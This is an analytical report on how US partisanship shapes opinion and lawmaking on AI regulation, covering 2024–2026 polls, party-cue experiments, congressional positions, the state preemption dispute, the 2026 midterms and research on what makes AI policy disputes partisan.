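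The consultancy FGS Global found a similar reversal in views about the free market. Among people who follow the news closely, 73% of Democrats said government stakes undermine the free market and hinder innovation, compared with about a quarter of Republicans. The panel did not represent all Americans, so the direction of the difference is more informative than its size.

By June 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support a different ownership proposal, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found that 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans supported transferring half of AI companies' stock when no sponsor was named. The two proposals differ too much for a fair test of party loyalty. The June proposal covered half of the stock in a single industry, while PUP asked about unspecified stakes in companies that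 already received public money. Party loyalty may still have played a part, because Trump had just announced a stake of the kind PUP asked about, while the June proposal came from a senator.

Asking the same question under two presidents is a better way to study the effect of who governs. The Pew Research Center asked Americans how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, first in 2024 under President Biden and again in February 2026 under President Trump. It also asked how much confidence they had in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The table, based on Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), gives the share of each party with little or no confidence.

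| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| The government to regulate AI | 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Companies to use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| Companies to use AI responsibly | 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 |

The party with more confidence in government in 2024 had less in 2026, but the parties did not polarise in the strict sense. The gap between them was 16 points in 2024 and 13 in 2026, and most people in both parties lacked confidence in government in both years. The parties did move apart on confidence in companies, where the gap grew from almost nothing to 12 points.

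The answers about companies also help to explain the change in views of government. Democrats' lack of confidence rose by 20 points for the government but only 6 for companies, so a more negative view of AI in general is unlikely to account for most of the change. Republicans' lack of confidence fell by similar amounts, 9 points for the government and 7 for companies, so much of their change could come from a warmer view of AI as a whole.

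Even so, 61% of Republicans had little or no confidence in a government that their own party led. That is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding from March 2025 that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Their trust may have fallen during the year, but Pew also changed the question from "trust" in the country to "confidence" in its government, so the two results do not measure a trend.

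Opinions of individual companies have also divided by party. The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of well-known companies. Axios reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Axios suggested that Trump's support for AI may be reassuring some Republicans, but also that young people, who lean Democratic, fear for entry-level jobs. If the second explanation is right, part of the gap is due to age.

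Anthropic's score in 2026 differed by only 1 point between Republicans and Democrats. Its dispute with the Pentagon may have stopped Republicans from warming to the company as they did to its rivals, but the dispute does not seem to have made Anthropic a favourite among Democrats.

The most detailed record of the change is *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026). Jones has surveyed 11 Americans a day since April 2024, asking how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", and converts their answers to a scale from −3 to +3. By the end of May 2026 he had 8,551 responses. Average support had fallen from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30, but it fell at different rates in the two parties. From December 2024, it was higher among Republicans than among Democrats.

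That was the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Jones hypothesises that support for a powerful new technology depends on how much power a person's own party has in the federal government. The timing fits, although Trump had not yet taken office, so people must have been reacting to the election or to what they expected next. The survey questions only eleven people a day, or about 330 a month, so each party's monthly average is imprecise, and all of them are members of Prolific, an online panel. The statement also doesn't mention government, and a person could want more AI development under strict state control, or less of both.

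### Experiments on party cues

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of party, because many other things changed between 2024 and 2026. An experiment can isolate it by showing similar people the same policy with different party cues, meaning information about who supports the policy.

In *Party over Policy*, Cohen (2003) gave liberal and conservative students a news report about either a generous or a strict welfare plan. When the report did not mention the parties, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the strict one. When it said which party in Congress supported the plan, students largely followed their own party, even if the plan went against their usual views. They also tended to deny that the party had influenced them.

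Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used Trump's habit of supporting both liberal and conservative positions on the same issue. They told some Americans that Trump supported the liberal position, told others that he supported the conservative one, and gave a third group no cue. Republicans tended to move towards whichever position they heard was his. The people most likely to follow him in either direction were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and, more surprisingly, self-described conservatives.

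Cohen's study used a welfare plan, and one of the issues in Barber and Pope's was a higher minimum wage. Both policies are simple to describe and work in much the same way whoever is in office, so a change in support is hard to explain as a judgement about who would carry them out. Much of the effect of government control of AI, by contrast, depends on what officials decide to do with it.

In its June 2026 survey, Verasight tested whether naming a proposal's sponsor changed support for it. It told 849 people that the proposal came from "a Senator" and another 841, chosen at random, that it came from Senator Bernie Sanders. The question was otherwise the same in substance. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it.

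A difference of 5 points between groups of this size could be due to chance. Verasight's margin of 2.8 points for the whole sample implies a design effect of about 1.4, so the margin for the difference is:

1.96 × √[1.4 × (0.69 × 0.31 ÷ 849 + 0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 841)] ≈ 0.053, or 5.3 points

Among Republicans, support dropped from 59% to 48%, according to Verasight, which did not publish the number of Republicans in each group. If each group had about 250, the margin of error would be roughly 10 points, so the 11-point drop is probably real, but the true effect could be anywhere from very small to about 20 points. Verasight's party figures also need some caution, because the 82% for Democrats, 77% for independents and 59% for Republicans average to 69% only if Republicans were roughly half of those who saw the unnamed version, which is a high share.

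Verasight did not publish the Democratic figure for the version that named Sanders. But an 11-point drop among Republicans would account for most or all of the 5-point drop overall, so his name probably had little effect on average support among everyone else. Support among Democrats may have had less room to rise, because 82% already supported the plan. If most of them still did, naming Sanders may have turned a plan backed by majorities of both parties into one that divided them, but the Republican figure of 48% is too close to half to be sure.

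Sanders's name also made opinions more intense. Strong support rose from 21% to 24% and strong opposition from 12% to 15%, while moderate support fell from 48% to 40%. Support among people under 30 fell from 81% to 69%, one of the largest drops, while support among people aged 30 to 49 stayed at 69%. These groups are small, but their results do not suggest that only older conservatives reacted to the name.

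People who recognised Sanders may reasonably have guessed that he wanted the government to vote the shares, which the question did not mention. In that case, some of the drop would reflect a better understanding of the bill rather than party loyalty. A third version naming Trump, who was also talking about public stakes that month, would have made the experiment more informative. If Republican support had risen above 59% in that version, it would have been hard to claim that Republicans objected to public ownership itself.

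### Judging the people in office

Opinions may also change with the president because people are judging the particular officials who would hold the government's power over AI companies. A Republican might have worried in 2024 that Biden's appointees would use AI rules to police speech, then stopped worrying when Trump won. A Democrat might have trusted Biden's regulators but now expect Trump's to punish companies that displease him. Both would have changed their answers to Pew's question without changing their principles or taking instructions from a party.

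Other people doubt the officials in charge because they themselves want more regulation. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that the administration would let the companies "do whatever they want", in remarks published in the Los Angeles Times.

The Pew results fit this explanation well. The question is about how well the government would perform, so people would naturally consider who was running it. The Axios Harris results fit less well, because OpenAI is not part of the government and a higher score for the company gives no official any power. Either Republicans and Democrats judged OpenAI's conduct differently, or politicians' attitudes to the company influenced their answers.

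Some polls from 2026 are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the explanation. In Verasight's June survey, 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans supported giving the federal government the authority to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. In disputes over safety between the government and AI companies, 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans wanted the government to have the final say. Trump was president, and his administration was in a dispute with Anthropic. If Democrats had mainly been thinking about who would use these powers, they should have been much more reluctant than Republicans. Similarly, 77% of Democrats told the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March that the government had done too little to regulate AI. At about the same time, 74% of Democrats told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

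People may answer this way because they do not think about the current president unless a question reminds them of him. "The federal government" could mean Trump's appointees or an institution that will outlast them. And if a system has been "found to pose a risk", someone unnamed has already made the hardest decision. Support might divide by party if respondents to the same question were told that a Trump appointee would decide what counts as a risk.

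A pollster could separate the two explanations by independently varying who proposes a law and who would administer it. Suppose the poll describes a licensing law that would take effect in 2029. Half the respondents hear that a Republican senator proposed it, and half that a Democrat did. Within each half, some hear that a Republican president's appointee would run the licensing office, and others that a Democratic president's appointee would. The table gives invented figures for Republican respondents, assuming that only one of the two facts affects them.

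| Sponsor | Who runs the office | Support if only the sponsor matters | Support if only the official matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican senator | Republican appointee | 65% | 65% |
| Republican senator | Democratic appointee | 65% | 45% |
| Democratic senator | Republican appointee | 45% | 65% |
| Democratic senator | Democratic appointee | 45% | 45% |

Both explanations predict the same answers in the first and last rows. People usually encounter these combinations because a president's own party tends to sponsor his policies, so ordinary polls cannot show which explanation is right. The middle rows would show how much the sponsor and the president's party each affect answers, and real answers would probably fall between the two columns. Verasight varied only the sponsor. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a related experiment that varies whether governments or private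 firms develop AI rules, and predicts that left-leaning people will prefer government rules more strongly than right-leaning people will. Telling respondents which party ran the government would make that design similar to the one in the table.

Interviewing the same people before and after a change of power would also help, ideally when Congress changes hands but the president stays in office. Pollsters could ask supporters of the party taking over Congress about an office run by the president's appointee and about a commission chosen from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, as in the Sanders bill. If these supporters judge each body by who would control it, their support for the commission should rise more than their support for the office. The result would be harder to interpret if their party's leaders began campaigning for the commission at the same time, because voters might be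 following their leaders.

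## Measuring the division among elected officials

If voters take some of their views on AI from party leaders, it matters how far those leaders disagree. Pollsters cannot easily find out, because Congress has only 535 voting members and few of them answer questionnaires. Researchers have to rely on politicians' public statements, surveys of less senior officials, and recorded votes. The two parties are far apart in their public statements on AI, but they hardly differed in the Senate's best-known vote on the subject.

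### What members of Congress say

In June 2026 Anusha Mathur, an assistant editor at NOTUS, classified as many members of Congress as she could by their views on AI. She used public statements and AI bills to sort members as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. Members who had sponsored a bill for more safeguards or made sceptical remarks usually counted as critical. As an example of such a remark, she cites Senator Ron Wyden's warning that without new rules the executive branch could "run roughshod" over Americans' privacy. Calling for deregulation to advance AI usually counted as positive, and her example is Senator Mike Lee, who had argued for easier permits for AI infrastructure.

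Nearly 70% of the Republicans in the database were positive about AI, and fewer than 15% were critical. Among Democrats, nearly 60% were critical and fewer than 15% were positive. The parties therefore differed by more than 40 points in the share who were critical. In several 2026 polls, the parties' voters differed by only 19 to 24 points in their answers about regulation, although those questions were not the same.

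Mathur gives the total as 256 members, but her party counts (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to 255. One missing member would change a party's percentage by less than a point. A more important limitation is that the database leaves out over half of Congress, because she could not find enough material on them. About 80 Democrats (nearly 60% of the 134) were critical, and about 80 Republicans (nearly 70% of the 118) were positive. Each party had roughly 260 to 270 members at the time, so Mathur found these views in about three in ten members of each party. The members left out may share their colleagues' views, or they may have said little because they had not made up their minds.

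Mathur also emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with her classification. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. Press officers for a number of Democrats complained that "critical" was too simple, and she moved a dozen of those members to "mixed". Without those changes, nearly 70% of Democrats would have counted as critical, about the same as the share of Republicans who counted as positive. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from "mixed" to "very positive".

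Dave Min, a California Democrat, was one of the dozen. He had told a roundtable that if politicians did not deal with AI's challenges, "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". After Mathur's email, he sent a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation" before turning to safety and jobs. He may well believe both statements, and it is hard to say which would better predict his vote on a licensing bill. Mathur concluded that some Democrats are uncomfortable looking anti-AI, perhaps because of the industry's campaign money, though some also worry about falling behind China.

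Mathur called her method "inherently subjective" and noted that very few members support or oppose AI unconditionally. The method would be more reliable if two people classified the same statements separately, with names and parties removed, and reported how often they agreed.

Even then, the categories would describe attitudes to AI, not to government control of it. Bernie Sanders captioned a video "Is AI inherently bad? Of course not" and said the question was who controls it. Lee wants easier permits for data centres, which would not settle whether a developer must report accidents. Tom McClintock, a California Republican, did address control when he told Mathur that "the less government is involved in this, the better", but none of the Republicans she spoke to opposed all regulation. The database is good evidence that the parties talk about AI very differently, but weaker evidence of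 how they would divide over a particular rule.

Mathur also cannot measure how much the parties have moved apart, because she has no earlier figures for comparison, though members told her that the gap had widened. In 2024 a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, blames Trump's hands-off approach for much of the change since then.

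### Surveys of local officials

In a survey, everyone answers the same question, including people who have never given a speech on the subject. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

The share of Republican officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68%, while among Democrats it rose from 75% to 84%. By 2023, most officials in both parties supported regulation. The partisan gap fell from 32 points to 16, so the parties were depolarising on this question, at least for a year.

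The officials differed less by party in what they expected from AI than in which policies they supported. Large majorities expected more surveillance and misinformation, and Democrats and Republicans had similar views on most of the risks and benefits. But Democrats were more likely to support many policies, including safety rules for AI systems, stronger antitrust law and audits of AI used in hiring. So a campaigner who persuades a Republican official that AI is dangerous may still have to persuade him that a federal agency would help.

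These figures are dated, since the second survey took place before Trump returned to office and before most of the current proposals existed. The officials also had little at stake. Most thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% did not feel well enough informed to do so. Members of Congress voting on a bill face pressure from lobbyists, party leaders and primary voters, and may vote differently from how they would answer a researcher.

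### The preemption dispute

Votes should be better evidence than statements or surveys because they have consequences. Even so, a lopsided vote can settle little, as the dispute over preempting state AI laws shows.

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year block on most state and local AI regulation into a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Republicans then held 53 seats, so the shares of each party voting for removal differed by about 2 percentage points, whichever party the lone senator came from. NOTUS notes that so many people had condemned the proposal by then that Senate Republicans seemed to have almost no choice.

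The vote removed one provision from one bill. Less than five months later, Republican lawmakers were promoting new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed the executive order that threatens states with lawsuits from a new Justice Department task force and the loss of some federal broadband money.

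On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework had no legal force over the states. In July the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, sought comments on a statement that existing federal rules override some state AI laws where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

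Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite a veto request from the technology industry, but Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a weaker one while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. No court had ruled on the suits, so federal pressure may have changed Colorado's law without any preemption taking effect, though the state may have had other reasons.

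The argument also divided Republicans. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, wrote a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A committee passed it without dissent. In February the White House told Utah's Republican Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state Senate. Fiefia later beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Opposition from the White House did not end his career, but one primary can't show what Utah Republicans think of AI rules.

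In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan worked on a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their first version, from June. That month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against a three-year freeze in a House draft. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, was narrower. It would stop states from placing new obligations on the largest developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

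On 19 November, after the midterms, Trahan published an outline of a revised version of the July bill, in which federal law would set only a minimum standard. If federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident and a state then set a deadline of three days, the July bill would block the state's deadline, but the revised version would let it stand. If the state's shorter deadline applied to fewer kinds of incident, it would be harder to tell which law was more protective, and the outline leaves room for lawsuits over such cases.

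By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed no general preemption of state AI laws, and Trahan had not released the full text of her new version. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia said that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave subjects such as fraud and children's safety to the states. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, defended a single national standard and warned that conflicting rules would hurt small companies most. They still agreed that AI needs more oversight, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

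### Why a 99 to 1 vote can hide a division

The Senate vote and the NOTUS database can both be accurate because they measure different things. A vote is a choice for or against a particular text. A Democrat who wanted strict state AI laws had a reason to remove the ten-year block, and so did a Republican who disliked AI regulation but thought the federal government should not dictate Utah's policy. Only one senator voted to keep the block, so almost every senator whom Mathur later classified as positive about AI voted the same way as the critics.

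A bill can also be too narrow to divide the parties. The House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 to 2. It bans publishing intimate images, including those made with AI, without the consent of the person shown, and a member can support that while opposing any control over how companies build frontier models.

Party leaders also decide which proposals reach a vote, and they have little reason to schedule ones that will fail. Suppose the parties agree on four of 20 AI proposals and take opposite sides on the other 16. If leaders hold votes on the four and on one of the 16, the parties will agree in 80% of the votes despite disagreeing on 80% of the proposals. Public statements, by contrast, probably exaggerate the division, because politicians like to talk about what sets them apart from their opponents and journalists like to report it.

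Bill sponsorship can fill part of this gap, because members can sponsor a bill that never reaches a vote. Unlike a speech, sponsorship commits them to a specific text. But sponsoring a bill that has no chance of passing carries little risk, and members sometimes do it mainly to please supporters. The most informative evidence would be a recorded vote on a measure that could become law, such as mandatory incident reporting. Congress has held very few such votes on frontier AI.

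### The midterm result

The midterms of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats more say over which AI proposals reach a vote. By 24 November the Associated Press had counted 259 House seats for Democrats and 173 for Republicans, according to its report in The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Three races were still undecided, one in Minnesota and two in Louisiana that were going to December runoffs. The elections left Democrats with 56 of the 100 Senate seats, including the independents who caucus with them.

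If all 56 senators in the Democratic majority vote for a bill, they need four Republicans to end debate. To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) quotes Trump as saying before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto", then adding that "at some point we'll probably make deals". The number of Republicans willing to support a particular bill will therefore matter more than the average distance between the parties.

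General statements are a poor guide to that number. After the election John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, promised to stop "the worst impulses of Democrat extremism", according to Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. A few years earlier he had introduced an AI accountability bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. His promise did not mention AI, and counting it as opposition to every AI rule that Democrats propose would be a mistake.

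Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. They now have more to lose if Congress blocks state AI laws, and Republicans in Washington have more reason to block them. Preemption could therefore become more partisan, even if nobody changes their mind about how strictly to regulate AI.

### Positions in the incoming Congress

The table shows how much the proposals differ within each party. Cantwell's and Trahan's positions come from the National Law Review and the others from MeriTalk.

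| Member | Party | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Yassamin Ansari, Arizona | Democrat | Pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people |
| Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan | Democrat | Create an independent technical agency with powers like those of the drug regulator |
| Maria Cantwell, Washington | Democrat | Enforce federal safety standards, with outside audits before release and incident reports |
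| Lori Trahan, Massachusetts | Democrat | Make developers liable for some harms, without preempting state law |
| Manny Rutinel, Colorado | Democrat | Require incident reports and independent reviews before major releases, and protect whistleblowers |
| James Talarico, Texas | Democrat | Tighten chip exports and train workers whom AI may displace |
| Josh Hawley, Missouri | Republican | Impose new liability on developers and operators |
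| Andrew Garbarino, New York | Republican | Work with Democrats on "practical measures", especially in cybersecurity |
| Jace Yarbrough, Texas | Republican | Beat China in AI investment and development |

Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, endorsed Ansari's plan, but not all Democrats want a pause. Under Cantwell's framework, a company that met every requirement could keep training larger models, which Ansari's pause would prevent. Trahan, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, both want developers to face more liability, and their bills may have more in common with each other than either has with a pause. Obernolte's July bill covered audits and incident reporting, as Cantwell's framework does, but he and the Democrats disagree about what should happen to state laws on those subjects.

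Democrats have also not settled who will handle AI in Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House AI committee as of October, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own powers, according to Semafor. Some Democrats who lead House committees have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. The companies can refuse this request unless Congress passes a law or issues a subpoena.

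There are also signs of cooperation. In November, two Democrats and a Republican became co-chairs of the new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members. They plan to help write AI bills and to advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions.

Republican leaders are willing to restrict the AI industry when the subject is China. In November both Jeffries and the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, supported using the annual defence bill to limit chip exports. One proposal would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China, although the Trump administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. A member who tells a reporter that government should leave AI alone may still vote for one of the strictest controls on the list.

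### Forecasts for 2027

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the newsletter Transformer the morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote that AI had not decided the election but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. He expected Congress to pass a tougher bill than the FRONTIER Act within the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models. He reasoned that Democrats needed only four Republican senators' votes, that defeat would make Republicans more willing to defy Trump, and that Trump might blame his advisers for the defeat and sign the bill.

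The National Law Review was more cautious, noting that Democrats disagree about licensing, liability and taxation, and that the 2028 presidential campaign will soon draw attention away. It gave children's online safety and chip exports the best chances. The Cato Institute also expected friction with the White House, but saw room for agreement on narrower issues such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two issues in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

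Hashim is right about the Senate arithmetic, but his forecast depends heavily on Trump, who wrote after the election that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". It is also unclear whether defeat will make Republicans more flexible. Many of the House Republicans who lost held competitive seats, and those who survived may worry more about a primary challenger than a Democratic opponent, even though most Republican voters in several 2026 polls wanted more regulation.

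## What turns an AI policy dispute into a party dispute

In 2021 Colorado's legislature passed a law on how insurers use AI, with Democrats in favour and Republicans opposed. A year later it restricted facial recognition, software that identifies people from their faces, and some of the Republicans who had argued hardest against the insurance law voted for the new one. Party membership alone therefore cannot explain why only the insurance law split the parties.

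Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, looked for the explanation in "partisan triggers", features of a policy debate that activate existing party loyalties. The four triggers they describe are how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area they attach it to.

### The survey and the five laws

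In December 2021 the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. The sample had about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a party gap of less than about 18 points could easily be due to chance. People who answer an email about AI are also probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

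The researchers then read the hearings, speeches and votes behind five state laws.

| Law | What it did | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened to the public the documents behind software that advises courts on releasing defendants before trial | Unanimously in favour |
| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers tell applicants, and get their consent, before AI reviews a video interview | Both parties in favour |
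| Illinois, 2021 | Made employers report applicants' race and ethnicity if AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | A small group of Republicans against |
| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their AI for discrimination and report the results | Democrats for, Republicans against |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools, and set interim rules | Democrats and some Republicans in favour |

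All five bills became law. The researchers left out failed bills because successful ones have fuller records, but this excludes the cases in which party loyalty did the most to defeat a bill. The Utah bill on frontier developers that failed after the White House opposed it would not have qualified. The evidence also dates from 2019 to 2022, mostly before the release of ChatGPT, and the laws concern how employers, insurers and officials use AI, not how developers build or release models.

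There are also too few cases to separate the effects of the triggers. The 2021 Illinois law addressed a new problem, racial bias, and used a more demanding tool, and either could explain why some Republicans voted against it. The four triggers are therefore more useful as a list of things to look for in a debate than for predicting votes.

### How people define the problem

The Idaho bill began as an attempt to keep racial bias out of bail decisions. Its sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, wanted proof that the software used in those decisions was unbiased. Another representative denied that the bias existed. A spokesman for the state's defence lawyers said the existing cash bail system was the real injustice, and called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". Its supporters then argued instead that nobody outside the company could see how the software weighed each fact about a defendant,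 which was true whatever one thought about race. Chaney dropped the requirement to prove the software unbiased, and the bill passed with no votes against it.

Republicans dominate Idaho's legislature, so a unanimous vote there is weaker evidence of bipartisan agreement than it would be in an evenly divided state. But the other states followed a similar pattern. Illinois Republicans supported a law about privacy and became less united when the subject was race. In Colorado, the insurance debate was about discrimination from the start, and legislators disagreed over whether insurers discriminated at all. In the survey, by contrast, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's "social and ethical risks" a major concern. They could agree partly because each could have a different risk in mind.

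In a more recent example, Trump signed an order in July 2025 called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Many Republicans believe that developers have trained their models to favour progressive views, while many Democrats worry that models treat black job applicants or borrowers unfairly. Both groups think that a company can build a slant into a model without telling its users, and both might support a rule that made developers publish the instructions they give their models on contested subjects. They are much less likely to agree on a bill against "woke AI" or "algorithmic racism", because each name is associated with one side of a political argument that began before AI.

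An AI policy dispute may have become a party dispute if a speaker's argument, without the word "AI", would have fitted easily into a speech about race, censorship or welfare ten years ago. Listeners can then probably guess which party's side to take without knowing anything about the bill.

Changing the definition won the Idaho law's supporters more votes but weakened the law. A defendant who believes the software is biased now has documents to read but no guarantee that anyone has tested the software.

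### Which tool they propose

Legislators who agree about a problem may still disagree about what the government should do about it. In the survey, 67% of Democrats favoured formal government regulation of AI, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred officials to monitor companies and offer incentives, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself. The parties also differed by about 31 points on increasing the government's own expertise in AI. The sample was small, but both gaps are too large to be due to chance. Jacobson and colleagues found no such difference on requiring companies to assess the risks of certain products, which 45% of all the legislators supported.

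The two Illinois laws show that a small extra requirement can matter. The 2019 law required only notice and consent, and a Republican supporter described it as a good personal protection bill. The 2021 law added a requirement to report to a state agency. Another Republican, Representative Wheeler, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water", pointing out that employers would pay no fee and need no application or certificate. Some of his colleagues still considered it an unacceptable burden on small businesses, although it carried no penalty.

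The researchers suspect that some agreement on light rules is a "pseudo-consensus", in which the two parties support the same rule for incompatible reasons. Democrats may accept a notice requirement as a first step, while Republicans may accept it because it makes further steps seem unnecessary. Representative Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, worried that notice alone would give employers cover to use a biased system.

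The voluntary testing scheme that Trump set up in June 2026 could win support from people who disagree about mandatory testing. Some supporters hope officials will learn enough from it to write a mandatory rule, while others like it because it is voluntary. Both groups can sincerely praise the scheme until a bill is introduced to make it compulsory. Asking supporters what the government should do next is a good way to find out whether they really agree.

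A strict policy tool does not always divide the parties. Colorado's pause on facial recognition was much stricter than the Illinois reporting rule, and it won Republican votes. In polls, voters also seem to care less than legislators about which tool is used. In the June 2026 Verasight survey, about eight in ten people in each party supported letting the federal government block the release of a risky AI system.

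### Who speaks for and against it

Legislators often judge a technical bill by who testifies about it. At the Colorado insurance hearings, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major changes. Twelve groups concerned with civil rights, consumers or economic justice supported it. No academics took part. The witness list made the vote predictable to someone familiar with American politics.

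The witness list for the facial recognition bill was harder to interpret. Six academics gave evidence, all in favour. The association of police chiefs, whose members would have to stop buying the software, also wanted a pause until there were rules to follow. Only two witnesses opposed the bill outright, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, a young company that sells facial recognition and had little experience of lobbying.

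In the survey, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as a group to listen to on AI. But on ethical and social questions, both parties ranked academics second out of seven groups. A business can also bring Republicans to support regulation if AI threatens its income. The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail payments, helped draft the Idaho bill. Its members lose money when courts release defendants without bail, and the software encouraged courts to do that. Writers and musicians might similarly bring Republicans to support regulation of frontier AI, since Steve Bannon has already taken up their complaint about copyright.

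Witness lists may partly result from division rather than cause it. Civil rights groups came to the insurance hearings because the bill was about discrimination, and they might not have come if it had been about data security. Adding six academics to the witness list would not necessarily have won any Republican votes.

Frontier AI companies are much better organised than Clearview was, and some of their owners are famous partisans. In his Senate campaign, Abdul El-Sayed called AI the most important issue and connected it to jobs and the cost of living, as Curi (2026) reported in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*. He also attacked his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, for benefiting from spending linked to Elon Musk. A Republican worried about losing her job to AI might have agreed with the first message, but she would have found the second harder to accept because it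 meant seeing her own party's candidate as part of the problem.

In a live debate, it is worth noticing whether speakers spend more time on what a rule would do or on who wants it.

### Which policy area they attach it to

Political scientists use "subsystem" to mean an established policy area, such as education or criminal justice, together with the committees, officials and lobby groups that regularly deal with it. Patterns of party conflict differ between subsystems. AI could belong to many of them, so people who want an AI law can choose the one where they expect the least resistance. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". It resembles the better-known practice of venue shopping, in which campaigners choose between institutions, perhaps going to court after losing in the legislature. A subsystem shopper may stay in the same legislature but present an AI bill as a matter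 of education instead of crime.

The Colorado facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, so Republicans who might have opposed restrictions on the police also had to consider cameras watching children. In Idaho, a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union discussing a bill about defendants described a lawsuit over software the state had used to make decisions about Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes. The example shifted the focus from defendants to whether the state should trust software it cannot inspect, and some sceptical legislators became interested.

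The survey suggests that the gap between the parties can vary widely with what AI is used for. 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of AI in police work outweighed its benefits. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65% and 29%. But the parties gave almost the same answers about self-driving cars and systems that recommend products and posts online.

Data centres are now the clearest example of an issue that could either become partisan or draw support from both parties. Linking them to climate policy brings in a long-standing party conflict, while linking them to electricity bills or a town's right to refuse unwanted building can appeal to Republicans such as Josh Hawley. On election day in 2026, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Bernie Sanders and Alexandria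 Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, want a national halt to data centre construction until the country has strong AI regulations. Their proposal connects a local complaint to the national argument about control of AI, and it may lose the support of some people who only wanted the data centre built somewhere else.

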